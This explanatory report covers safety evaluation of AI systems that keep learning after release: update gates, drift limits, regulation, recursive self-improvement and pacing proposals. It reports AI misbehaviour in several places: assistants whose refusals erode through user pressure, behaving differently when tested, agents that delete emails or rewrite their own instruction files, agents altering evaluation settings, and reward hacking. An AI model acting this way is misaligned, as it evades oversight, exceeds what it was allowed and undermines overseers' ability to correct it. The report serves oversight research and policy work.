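A developer has to know about an agent's bad habit before retraining the agent to fix it. With a frozen model, developers can find many bad habits by testing before release, because people use the same checkpoint that the developers tested. If a system keeps learning during use, those tests cover only its starting point.

### Why release tests go out of date

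The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, users often object to its refusals, and many who say they are security professionals are telling the truth. If the assistant learns to satisfy users, it may come to treat an objection as a good reason to comply, so its refusals weaken even though nobody has attacked it. It might also pick up knowledge of exploits from security researchers, or learn to recognise the systematic style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests than in ordinary use.

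Testing more often is expensive because each copy has its own history, so a result for one may not hold for another. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. That would make 720,000 new versions a day, compared with about five a day for Cursor's Composer. Current evaluations cost too much to repeat anywhere near that often. Models might also adapt to the tests, especially if the results feed back into training. Evaluators can prevent that by switching learning off during a test, but this doesn't reduce the cost.

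Developers also lose what *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the last-mover advantage. Safety training is among the last changes to a frozen model's weights, but a continual learner keeps learning from users' data after that training.

This makes behavioural audits harder. Automated tools can put a frozen model through thousands of scenarios, but an agent with months of memories may behave differently from one with none. Auditors could write an artificial memory of the same size, but imitating the chains of cause and effect in a real one is much harder. For example, an agent might take a shortcut in March, earn praise for it, and build all of April's work on it. Auditors could instead test real copies at intervals, which would be expensive, or test the agent without its memories and hope the results carry over. The essay expresses cautious optimism about the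 last option if the agent learns through text and can't move far from the tested version. But in Shao and colleagues' experiment, notes alone weakened the coding agent's refusals.

Removing dangerous material from training data also protects less if a model keeps learning after deployment. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) presents this filtering as a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download, because knowledge a model never had is harder to bring out. A frozen model can still read dangerous documents in its context window, but it can absorb and combine only a limited amount there. A continual learner could build up the missing knowledge over weeks.

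Companies also monitor systems in use, though monitors designed around the released version may miss faults that develop later.

### Following one assistant's trajectory

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system's behaviour changes over time, as well as how it behaves at the start. The system's internal state, *z*, changes as it learns and may include billions of weights and thousands of notes, so they summarise its effects in a behavioural profile, *b*. Psychologists similarly describe people by their traits instead of by everything that has happened to them. The profile covers capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses a request). The behavioural trajectory is how this profile changes over time.

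Suppose a security firm uses a coding assistant that keeps notes. On Monday, an employee asks it to break into a login page and it refuses. The employee explains that the page belongs to a client who ordered the test, and the assistant writes a note that this user has permission. The note changes *z*. On Tuesday, the assistant helps with a similar request and records which method worked. After a few weeks of such notes, the assistant treats every request from the firm as an authorised test and no longer asks who owns the target.

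In this invented example, evaluators test the firm's copy of the assistant and a games studio's copy every ten sessions. The first figure in each pair is the percentage of break-in tasks the copy solves, and the second is the percentage of harmful requests it refuses.

| Sessions completed | Security firm | Games studio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 / 95 | 20 / 95 |
| 10 | 28 / 93 | 21 / 95 |
| 20 | 37 / 88 | 22 / 94 |
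| 30 | 47 / 80 | 22 / 94 |

Suppose the developer considers a copy unsafe if it solves more than 40% of the tasks and refuses fewer than 85% of the requests. Release tests would cover only the first row, where both copies look safe. At session 20, a forecast that repeated the last ten sessions' changes would have the security firm's copy solving 46% of the tasks and refusing 83% of the requests by session 30. The developer could then pause that copy's learning before it became unsafe.

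The profile leaves out an assistant's specific knowledge, such as a client's password in its notes, and its tools and permissions. These also affect what the assistant does. Of two assistants with the same profile, the one that can reach a client's live servers is more dangerous.

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to explore where such paths can lead by building sandboxes, controlled environments in which many copies of the system go through long series of sessions. Evaluators can script the sessions, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, they switch off learning and measure each copy's profile. The results show what the system can become and how likely each outcome is.

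The same records can train a forecasting program that predicts the system's later profile, with a margin of uncertainty, from its current state and some upcoming inputs. This requires no knowledge of how the system works inside. Researchers have already done something similar within a single session, using a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context window. The map matters most for ordinary use because it shows how often harmless work leads to bad outcomes, while the forecast matters more against an attacker who is deliberately steering a system.

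### Obstacles to forecasting

Forecasts work only when small differences in a system's state have small effects. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially. Suppose evaluators can predict an assistant's refusal rate to within 0.1 percentage points now, but the uncertainty doubles with each session. The uncertainty would reach 10 points in about seven sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only three or four sessions.

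Testing can also miss some patterns of behaviour entirely. A system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into from different starting points. Suppose one in 1,000 histories of what the system experiences leads to a harmful attractor. Evaluators who run 500 histories have about a 61% chance of never seeing it, but about 1,000 copies of a product with a million copies would end up there. An attacker could search for such a history, and the harmful behaviour might last long after the attack.

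Testers can detect chaos from one pair of diverging copies, or a harmful attractor from one bad run, but they can't rule out either problem no matter how many runs go well. Nobody knows how common these problems are in real systems. A forecast based on the first 50 rounds of Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation would probably have missed the agent's sudden change after one generous refund.

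Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems that are easier to predict. An update rule can shrink small differences between similar states. A developer can also stop a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, or install a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when predictions begin to fail. Seeking novelty makes a system more sensitive to small differences, but avoiding surprise may leave it stuck in an attractor.

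They also answer several objections:

- Perhaps no general-purpose learner can avoid both obstacles. They accept that this is possible and say only experiments can settle it.
- Users already build so many kinds of agent that nobody can test them all before release. They agree that better methods are needed, and see theirs as part of the answer.
- Existing output filters may be enough. They reply that filters catch clearly harmful text but could miss new abilities, or notice them too late.
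- Developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to see what they might become. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this ignores what each copy goes on to experience.
- Evaluators could run full tests after every learning step, as researchers do with simpler learners. They consider this impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user.

The case for forecasting depends on how a product learns. Cursor tests every new checkpoint of Composer before release. All users share the same weights, so the number of versions to test doesn't grow with the number of users. The case for forecasting is much stronger for private memories and adapters, which can differ for each user. But forecasting is still a research proposal, and Pacchiardi and colleagues report no sandbox experiments of their own.

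### Testing each update before release

An update gate is a set of tests that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends updating the model offline, then testing new skills, old skills and safety limits together against criteria set in advance.

If a gate compares each version only with the previous one and allows a loss of one point, 20 updates can all pass and together lose 20 points. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a test for software that plans a car's movements, prevents this by comparing every update with the version first deployed. It also counts the individual cases that got worse, which an improved average could hide. Its results can depend on whether the software's plans are only compared with recorded driving or carried out in a simulation, so a gate that relies on recordings alone may pass the wrong version.

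Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a gate for medical AI and tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases the model catches, and specificity is the share of other patients it correctly clears. A drift score from 0 to 1 measures how far new patient data differ from the old. The gate applies these rules in order:

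| Result for the new version | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity below 0.65 | Reject |
| Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or a marked fall from the fixed reference | Send to clinicians for review |
| Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 | Approve with conditions |
| None of these | Approve |

The original model had a sensitivity of 0.723, and the gate allowed a drop of up to 0.015. One update scored 0.702, well above the minimum but 0.021 below the original, so the gate sent it for review. The next version passed with a lower score, 0.697, so the limit on drops evidently doesn't apply in every case.

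A separate alarm monitors the version already in use, because keeping that version offers no protection if changed conditions make it fail too. In the last trial, the researchers added 25,000 corrupted records. The new version's sensitivity fell to 0.428 and the gate rejected it, but the released version also failed on the corrupted data, which set off the alarm.

Afdideh and colleagues designed the difficult cases to trigger particular decisions, and they describe the thresholds as illustrative. The trial therefore shows that a gate can follow written rules, but not that these rules would protect patients. The drift score also did well on real differences between two hospitals, giving no false alarms and detecting every shift when batches had at least 500 patients. But it can't detect a change in how symptoms relate to the disease.

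### Drift limits, rollback and staged release

A gate tests one update at a time, while a drift limit caps how far the model can move in total from a tested checkpoint. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that crossing such a limit should automatically trigger a new evaluation. Refusals and other critical behaviours need their own limits, because a limit on average behaviour can miss changes in them. Suppose a limit allows a model to change its answers to 2% of 1,000 test prompts, and ten of the 1,000 are harmful requests. A model that starts complying with all ten has changed only 1% of its answers, which is within the limit.

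Checking the model's internal mechanisms might take less work than testing its behaviour. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 features produce refusals, they could check those features after every update and perhaps detect a change before it appeared in the model's answers. But the Initiative acknowledges that suitable tools don't exist yet, and the refusal direction that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked predicted safety poorly.

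Version records help when a fault gets past these checks. They should link each checkpoint to the data that produced it and to its test results. If a fault persists once it appears, investigators can find the first faulty checkpoint by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 saved checkpoints. Records are harder to keep for products that learn separately for each user, because every copy has its own history, which may contain private information.

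Rollback restores an earlier checkpoint or set of notes. It is quick if the company has kept them, but it discards the useful lessons learned since then. If the notes are readable, a developer may be able to delete only the bad lesson. Neither method can recall an email the agent has already sent or a note that another agent has copied.

In a staged release, a small group of users gets the new version first. *Position* (2026) points to the ride-hailing company Lyft, which switches between policies in live use to measure their effects. Staged release can reveal sudden faults that tests miss, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, because the first users liked it. A week's trial of every update would also rule out a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, and the training data would no longer come from the latest version. A company that wants longer trials may therefore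 have to accept slower or less stable learning.

### Medical devices in the United States

US medical-device rules already include a way to approve changes in advance. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 law, the agency can also authorise a predetermined change control plan, and changes that follow the plan need no further application. The plan is optional. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends three parts:

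- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, which should also cover their combined effect.

In a webinar on the previous version, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make the system faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. If retraining makes it 20% faster and both stay above those levels, the manufacturer can release the update and record what it did. The manufacturer would have to apply again to use a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

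The manufacturer of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has already updated it under an authorised plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data it had not trained on. It also had to do no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. These requirements combine a fixed reference with a comparison against the previous version.

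Officials said the guidance also covers devices that update automatically, and suggested that manufacturers set clear boundaries for such updates. Afdideh and colleagues report that, in practice, manufacturers generally lock devices once they are on the market. Fibresolve was also a locked device, which its manufacturer retrained and tested as a new version. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that an authorised plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

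The system for reporting problems is weaker than the approval process. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on 823 AI devices. The review found that the FDA's database can't capture a gradual decline in accuracy because no single event triggers a report. A device could miss slightly more cancers each month without causing a reportable incident.

The FDA's approach works best when a device has a narrow purpose and a measurable standard of accuracy. A general assistant has neither, and its developer couldn't list everything it might learn from a million users. But the developer could still say in advance which parts may change, which abilities must not decline and what will stop an update.

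### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act refers explicitly to systems that continue to learn after release. Its main provisions apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, recruitment and education. Before selling one, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

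Article 43(4) makes an exception for changes that the provider defined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't say how detailed the description must be. "The system will improve its accuracy" might be too vague, but it would be impossible to list every new weight in advance. The EU's medical-device law also applies to medical AI, and it has no direct equivalent of the Act's "substantial modification", so a change that is acceptable under one law might still need review under the other. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

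Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased output influences what it learns next. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly favours graduates of one university. The company interviews and hires more of them, and those hires become training data that reinforces the bias. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and mitigate any loops that remain. The article doesn't prescribe a method, but the company could sometimes interview applicants the tool ranked low, to collect data that wasn't shaped by the tool's choices.

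The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices (Barnes & Thornburg, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). Manufacturers designing learning devices today have time to prepare, but don't yet know how much detail their plans for changes will need.

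### Rules written for fixed models

Many AI rules are written for models that don't change after release. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that these rules could fail to cover much of what happens once models learn in use. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, for example, identify models that need extra scrutiny by the computing power used to train them. That figure becomes a poorer guide if a model gains abilities afterwards, and an agent that learns only through notes may gain them without any further training.

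One-off audits have the same weakness. An auditor might find that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one copy could later learn enough to do so during years of work in a university laboratory. Some lawyers and researchers would rather regulate the companies that develop models than the models themselves. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, considers this promising but warns that it could also fail if the important changes happen after a model leaves the company.

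How serious that problem is depends on who controls the updates. Cursor controls every step of Composer's updates, so a regulator could inspect the whole process at one company. If customers keep and train their own copies, the developer may not know what those copies have learned. Regulators could then either examine individual copies, which might expose users' private data, or restrict how developers allow their models to change.

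Liability also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but probably had no way to detect it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model, and the software company chose to put a learning system into a business where discrimination is a known risk. Update records would help a court determine when the discrimination began, but the court would still have to decide which of the three had a duty to prevent it.

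## Could self-directed improvement outrun human oversight?

People need time to test a new version, trace a fault and decide who should have prevented it. They may not have enough time if AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors.

Recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. Dario Amodei describes both ends of the range in a passage quoted in Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). At one end, AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs, such as writing code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor would build the next. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to in the near future.

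Faster improvement doesn't have to weaken oversight. A system could double its efficiency every month while people still set its goals, understood its changes and could switch it off. Oversight could also fail when a system improves slowly, for example if a fault in its tests spread unnoticed to every new version for years.

### When progress feeds on itself

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would make the software more efficient still. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each new gain takes more work.

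The balance depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the simplest case,

efficiency = (total research effort so far)^r

Each doubling of the total takes twice as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers now work 2^r times as fast, so

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2 / 2^r

The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

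| Returns (r) | Each doubling time, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 years |

When r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, so growth speeds up. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would occur within 7.7 years. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the model describes at most the early part of an acceleration.

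To estimate the returns to research effort, Eth and Davidson compared the growth of software efficiency in several areas of computing with the growth in the number of researchers. Efficiency probably grew faster, which in their model means that progress would accelerate. However, the number of researchers is a rough measure of effort. If researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year, some of the progress came from that, and the true returns are lower than estimated.

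### What could slow the loop

AI researchers would still need chips to run experiments. Suppose progress depends equally on the number of researchers and on computing power. Doubling the researchers alone would then make research only 1.41 times as fast. With returns of 1.2, each doubling would take 1.32 times as long as the last, so progress would slow down. Training time also limits progress. If each new model takes three months to train, a laboratory can produce only four generations a year, however many researchers it runs.

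Eth and Davidson accept that both obstacles would slow progress, but they expect AI researchers to work around them. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a run that takes three months might later take six weeks. If this continued, AI could become dramatically more advanced within months, even with a fixed number of chips.

The models' own limitations are another obstacle. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, pointed to models' remaining weaknesses, such as judgement and checking their own work. A model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive, because other parts of the research still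 limit the pace.

Patel asked for reasons why progress might stall, so the answers aren't forecasts. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, which develops open models, suggested that models might master every test and training environment people build and still do poorly in the real world. This would be more likely if continual learning also remained unsolved. Millidge called this scenario unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that carry over to new situations. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said that whether progress stalls depends on how far today's training recipe is from the best learner a chip could run. If the gap is small, even millions of AI researchers would have little left to find.

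### The evidence of 2026

The best evidence of a feedback loop is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, though the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other laboratories. METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

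A faster pace doesn't yet show that returns are above 1, because research speeds up while AI takes over work from people, even if returns are only 0.7. The slowdown would come once AI had taken over all the work. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where the weaknesses Schulman described matter least.

METR's report nevertheless changed some forecasts sharply. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had moved its dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also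 gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The forecasters used several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in how much of Anthropic's research work AI does | Late 2027 |
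| Continuing the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |

The last three methods don't assume that AI speeds up research any further, so a date in 2027 doesn't depend on a feedback loop. But several of the methods use evidence from a single company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The forecasters' most aggressive earlier model also gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's report. They were right to change their minds, but a model that was so far off in August is a weak basis for predicting a specific month in 2027.

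### Faults that later versions inherit

Whether people could still correct a self-improving system depends largely on which parts of itself it can change. If a coding agent gives itself a faulty search tool, it solves fewer tasks, its score falls, and the selection process favours other versions. This process doesn't correct a faulty evaluator, because the evaluator produces the score.

A flaw in a data filter can get worse with each new model. Suppose a filter removes training examples in which an assistant admits that it isn't sure. The next model learns to sound too confident. If that model writes the next filter, it may remove even more of these examples. Safety behavior could drift in the same way if each model selects the safety examples for the next one.

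Small losses in an evaluator can also add up, as they do when a release gate compares each version only with the one before. If a system rewrites its evaluator every generation, and each rewrite catches 2% fewer faults than the previous one, the 20th rewrite will catch only about two-thirds as many as the original.

A faulty goal would be the hardest flaw for a system to repair by itself, because the system judges every proposed change by that goal. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, adopts new code only after proving that the code serves its current goal better. If that goal were wrong, the proofs would still be valid, and the machine would have no reason to accept a correction.

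### Why a safety test can expire

Open-ended systems create a further difficulty, because they are meant to produce things that nobody has seen before. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, start from Hughes and colleagues' definition, which requires later results to become harder to predict for an observer who has studied only the early ones. They define the estimated risk of a future result A as

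R(A) = E[harm from A | what the observer knows at time t]

A result counts as safe if R(A) is at most a chosen limit, ε. Certification fails when one future result is within the limit but a later one exceeds it.

Suppose a system designs new chemicals, and inspectors accept up to a 1 in 1,000 risk of serious harm. They study the first 100 designs and estimate that similar ones carry a risk of 1 in 10,000. By design 500, the system has moved on to a new class of compounds with a risk of 1 in 100. The inspectors judged the early designs correctly, but their approval was little evidence that design 500 was safe.

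Sheth and colleagues also describe reports of such problems in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. One copy began deleting a user's emails after condensing its context and losing an instruction to ask first. Another set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file defining its own behaviour, and people noticed the change only two weeks later. Neither agent was fully open-ended, and two isolated incidents don't show how often such failures occur.

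An unpredictable system isn't always dangerous. Go players couldn't predict AlphaGo's moves, but the program could only place stones on a board. Restricting a system's reach can therefore contain some of the harm even when nobody knows what it will produce. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their claim about losing alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

Learnability gives people a chance to keep up by studying earlier results, but only if they have time. An engineer who needs two days to understand each new design can keep up with one a week but not three a day. Faster improvement can therefore weaken oversight even if the system never resists it. Hughes and colleagues argue that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together, partly because people can't make good use of a system they can't follow. Sheth and colleagues want the risks addressed before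 development goes further.

### Evaluators the system cannot edit

One protection is to keep the evaluator, data filters and records on computers that the system can't change. The system then couldn't make a fault in the evaluator worse by rewriting it, and people could still correct the fault. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its archive and its rule for choosing parents where its agents couldn't change them. But a rule against editing isn't enough without strong security, since OpenAI agents altered evaluation settings in July 2026.

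A system can also exploit a faulty evaluator without editing it, as in reward hacking. Evaluators go out of date too. Sheth and colleagues point out that limits suited to an early version of a system may stop working once it has new skills, so people have to keep improving the evaluator themselves.

Outside evaluators can look for faults that a company's staff have missed. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legally requiring frontier companies to have evaluators with access similar to that of employees. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommends similar steps. However, METR's report on Anthropic showed that a company that can redact the evidence also limits what everyone else can check.

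### Human approval between generations

A company could also require people to approve each new model before it helps build the next, but this would take a lot of work. Suppose AI researchers make 10,000 changes to the training process in one generation, and a person needs ten minutes to check each change. Twenty full-time reviewers would take about two weeks. If the next generation brought 40,000 changes, the same reviewers would take more than eight weeks.

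Reviewers under pressure to move on might approve changes they hadn't understood. AI reviewers could work faster but might share the blind spots of the model that made the changes. People's time would be better spent checking every change to the goal, the data filters and the evaluator, and only a sample of the rest. A bad change to one of those three parts could affect every later generation, and it is less likely to lower a score than a bad change elsewhere.

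### Amodei's waiting period

A legal waiting period would give reviewers time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on risks could keep up. The November essay proposes that for the first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

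Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, although the proposal is not law. It can still use a new model for safety and security work during that time, as Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The company has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

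Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. If six more generations would take AI beyond human control, 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

Even these figures overstate the lost progress, because they assume that research stops during each wait, when researchers could carry on with the previous model. If the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast, the company would lose about two days of progress at the new speed during a 14-day wait, and about two weeks during a 90-day wait. A wait is therefore useful mainly because it gives people time to study a model before it influences its successors.

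The rule also needs a clear starting point, which a continual learner may not have. A company that released a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, would produce 288 of them in 60 days. Each might be only slightly more capable than the last, so none would clearly trigger the wait. A regulator could compare every checkpoint with a fixed reference and start the wait when the total gain crossed a threshold. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as safety work, since a better way to find errors in training can make a model both safer and more capable.

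Other critics object to Anthropic's role. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that by competing to lead on both capability and safety, Anthropic draws its rivals further into the race for superintelligence. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, but believes its example makes other companies safer. He also wants outside control, including a federal law that states could go beyond, and he would not let companies escape liability just by complying with it.

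### A request for the means to slow down

No company wants to wait while its competitors continue. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to help solve this problem by supporting an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, Schulman and the chief scientist of OpenAI.

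The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. This made it easier for people with different views to sign, but it leaves the hardest decisions open: who would choose the pace, how countries would check one another, and what would justify a slowdown. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, the tools might arrive too late. Schulman wrote in a comment on the letter that laboratories should start designing them without waiting for the government.

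Progress since July has been limited. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help the two countries respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either one develops AI.

### Bans

Some people want to stop the most advanced AI development. Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is, and argues that the driver has to stop, not just slow down. Lifland and colleagues also favour an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, arguing that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and that people can build AI safely if they take enough care.

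This disagreement depends partly on what people could learn while development continued slowly. If studying each new model shows how to control the next, a slower pace could make development much safer. But the delay would mostly postpone the danger if the dangerous change comes without warning, or if nobody understands the models any better after 90 days.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

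In September, Representative Ro Khanna announced a separate bill that would include a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). As of early December, neither bill is law. The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass in the current Republican-controlled Congress, though Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

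The main practical objection to a ban is that it is hard to define what it should cover. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would outlaw. A ban aimed only at recursive self-improvement would face a similar problem. If it covered every use of AI to improve AI, it would outlaw the work in which AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If it covered only systems that improve themselves with no human involvement, a company could avoid it by having one employee approve each new generation without reading the changes.
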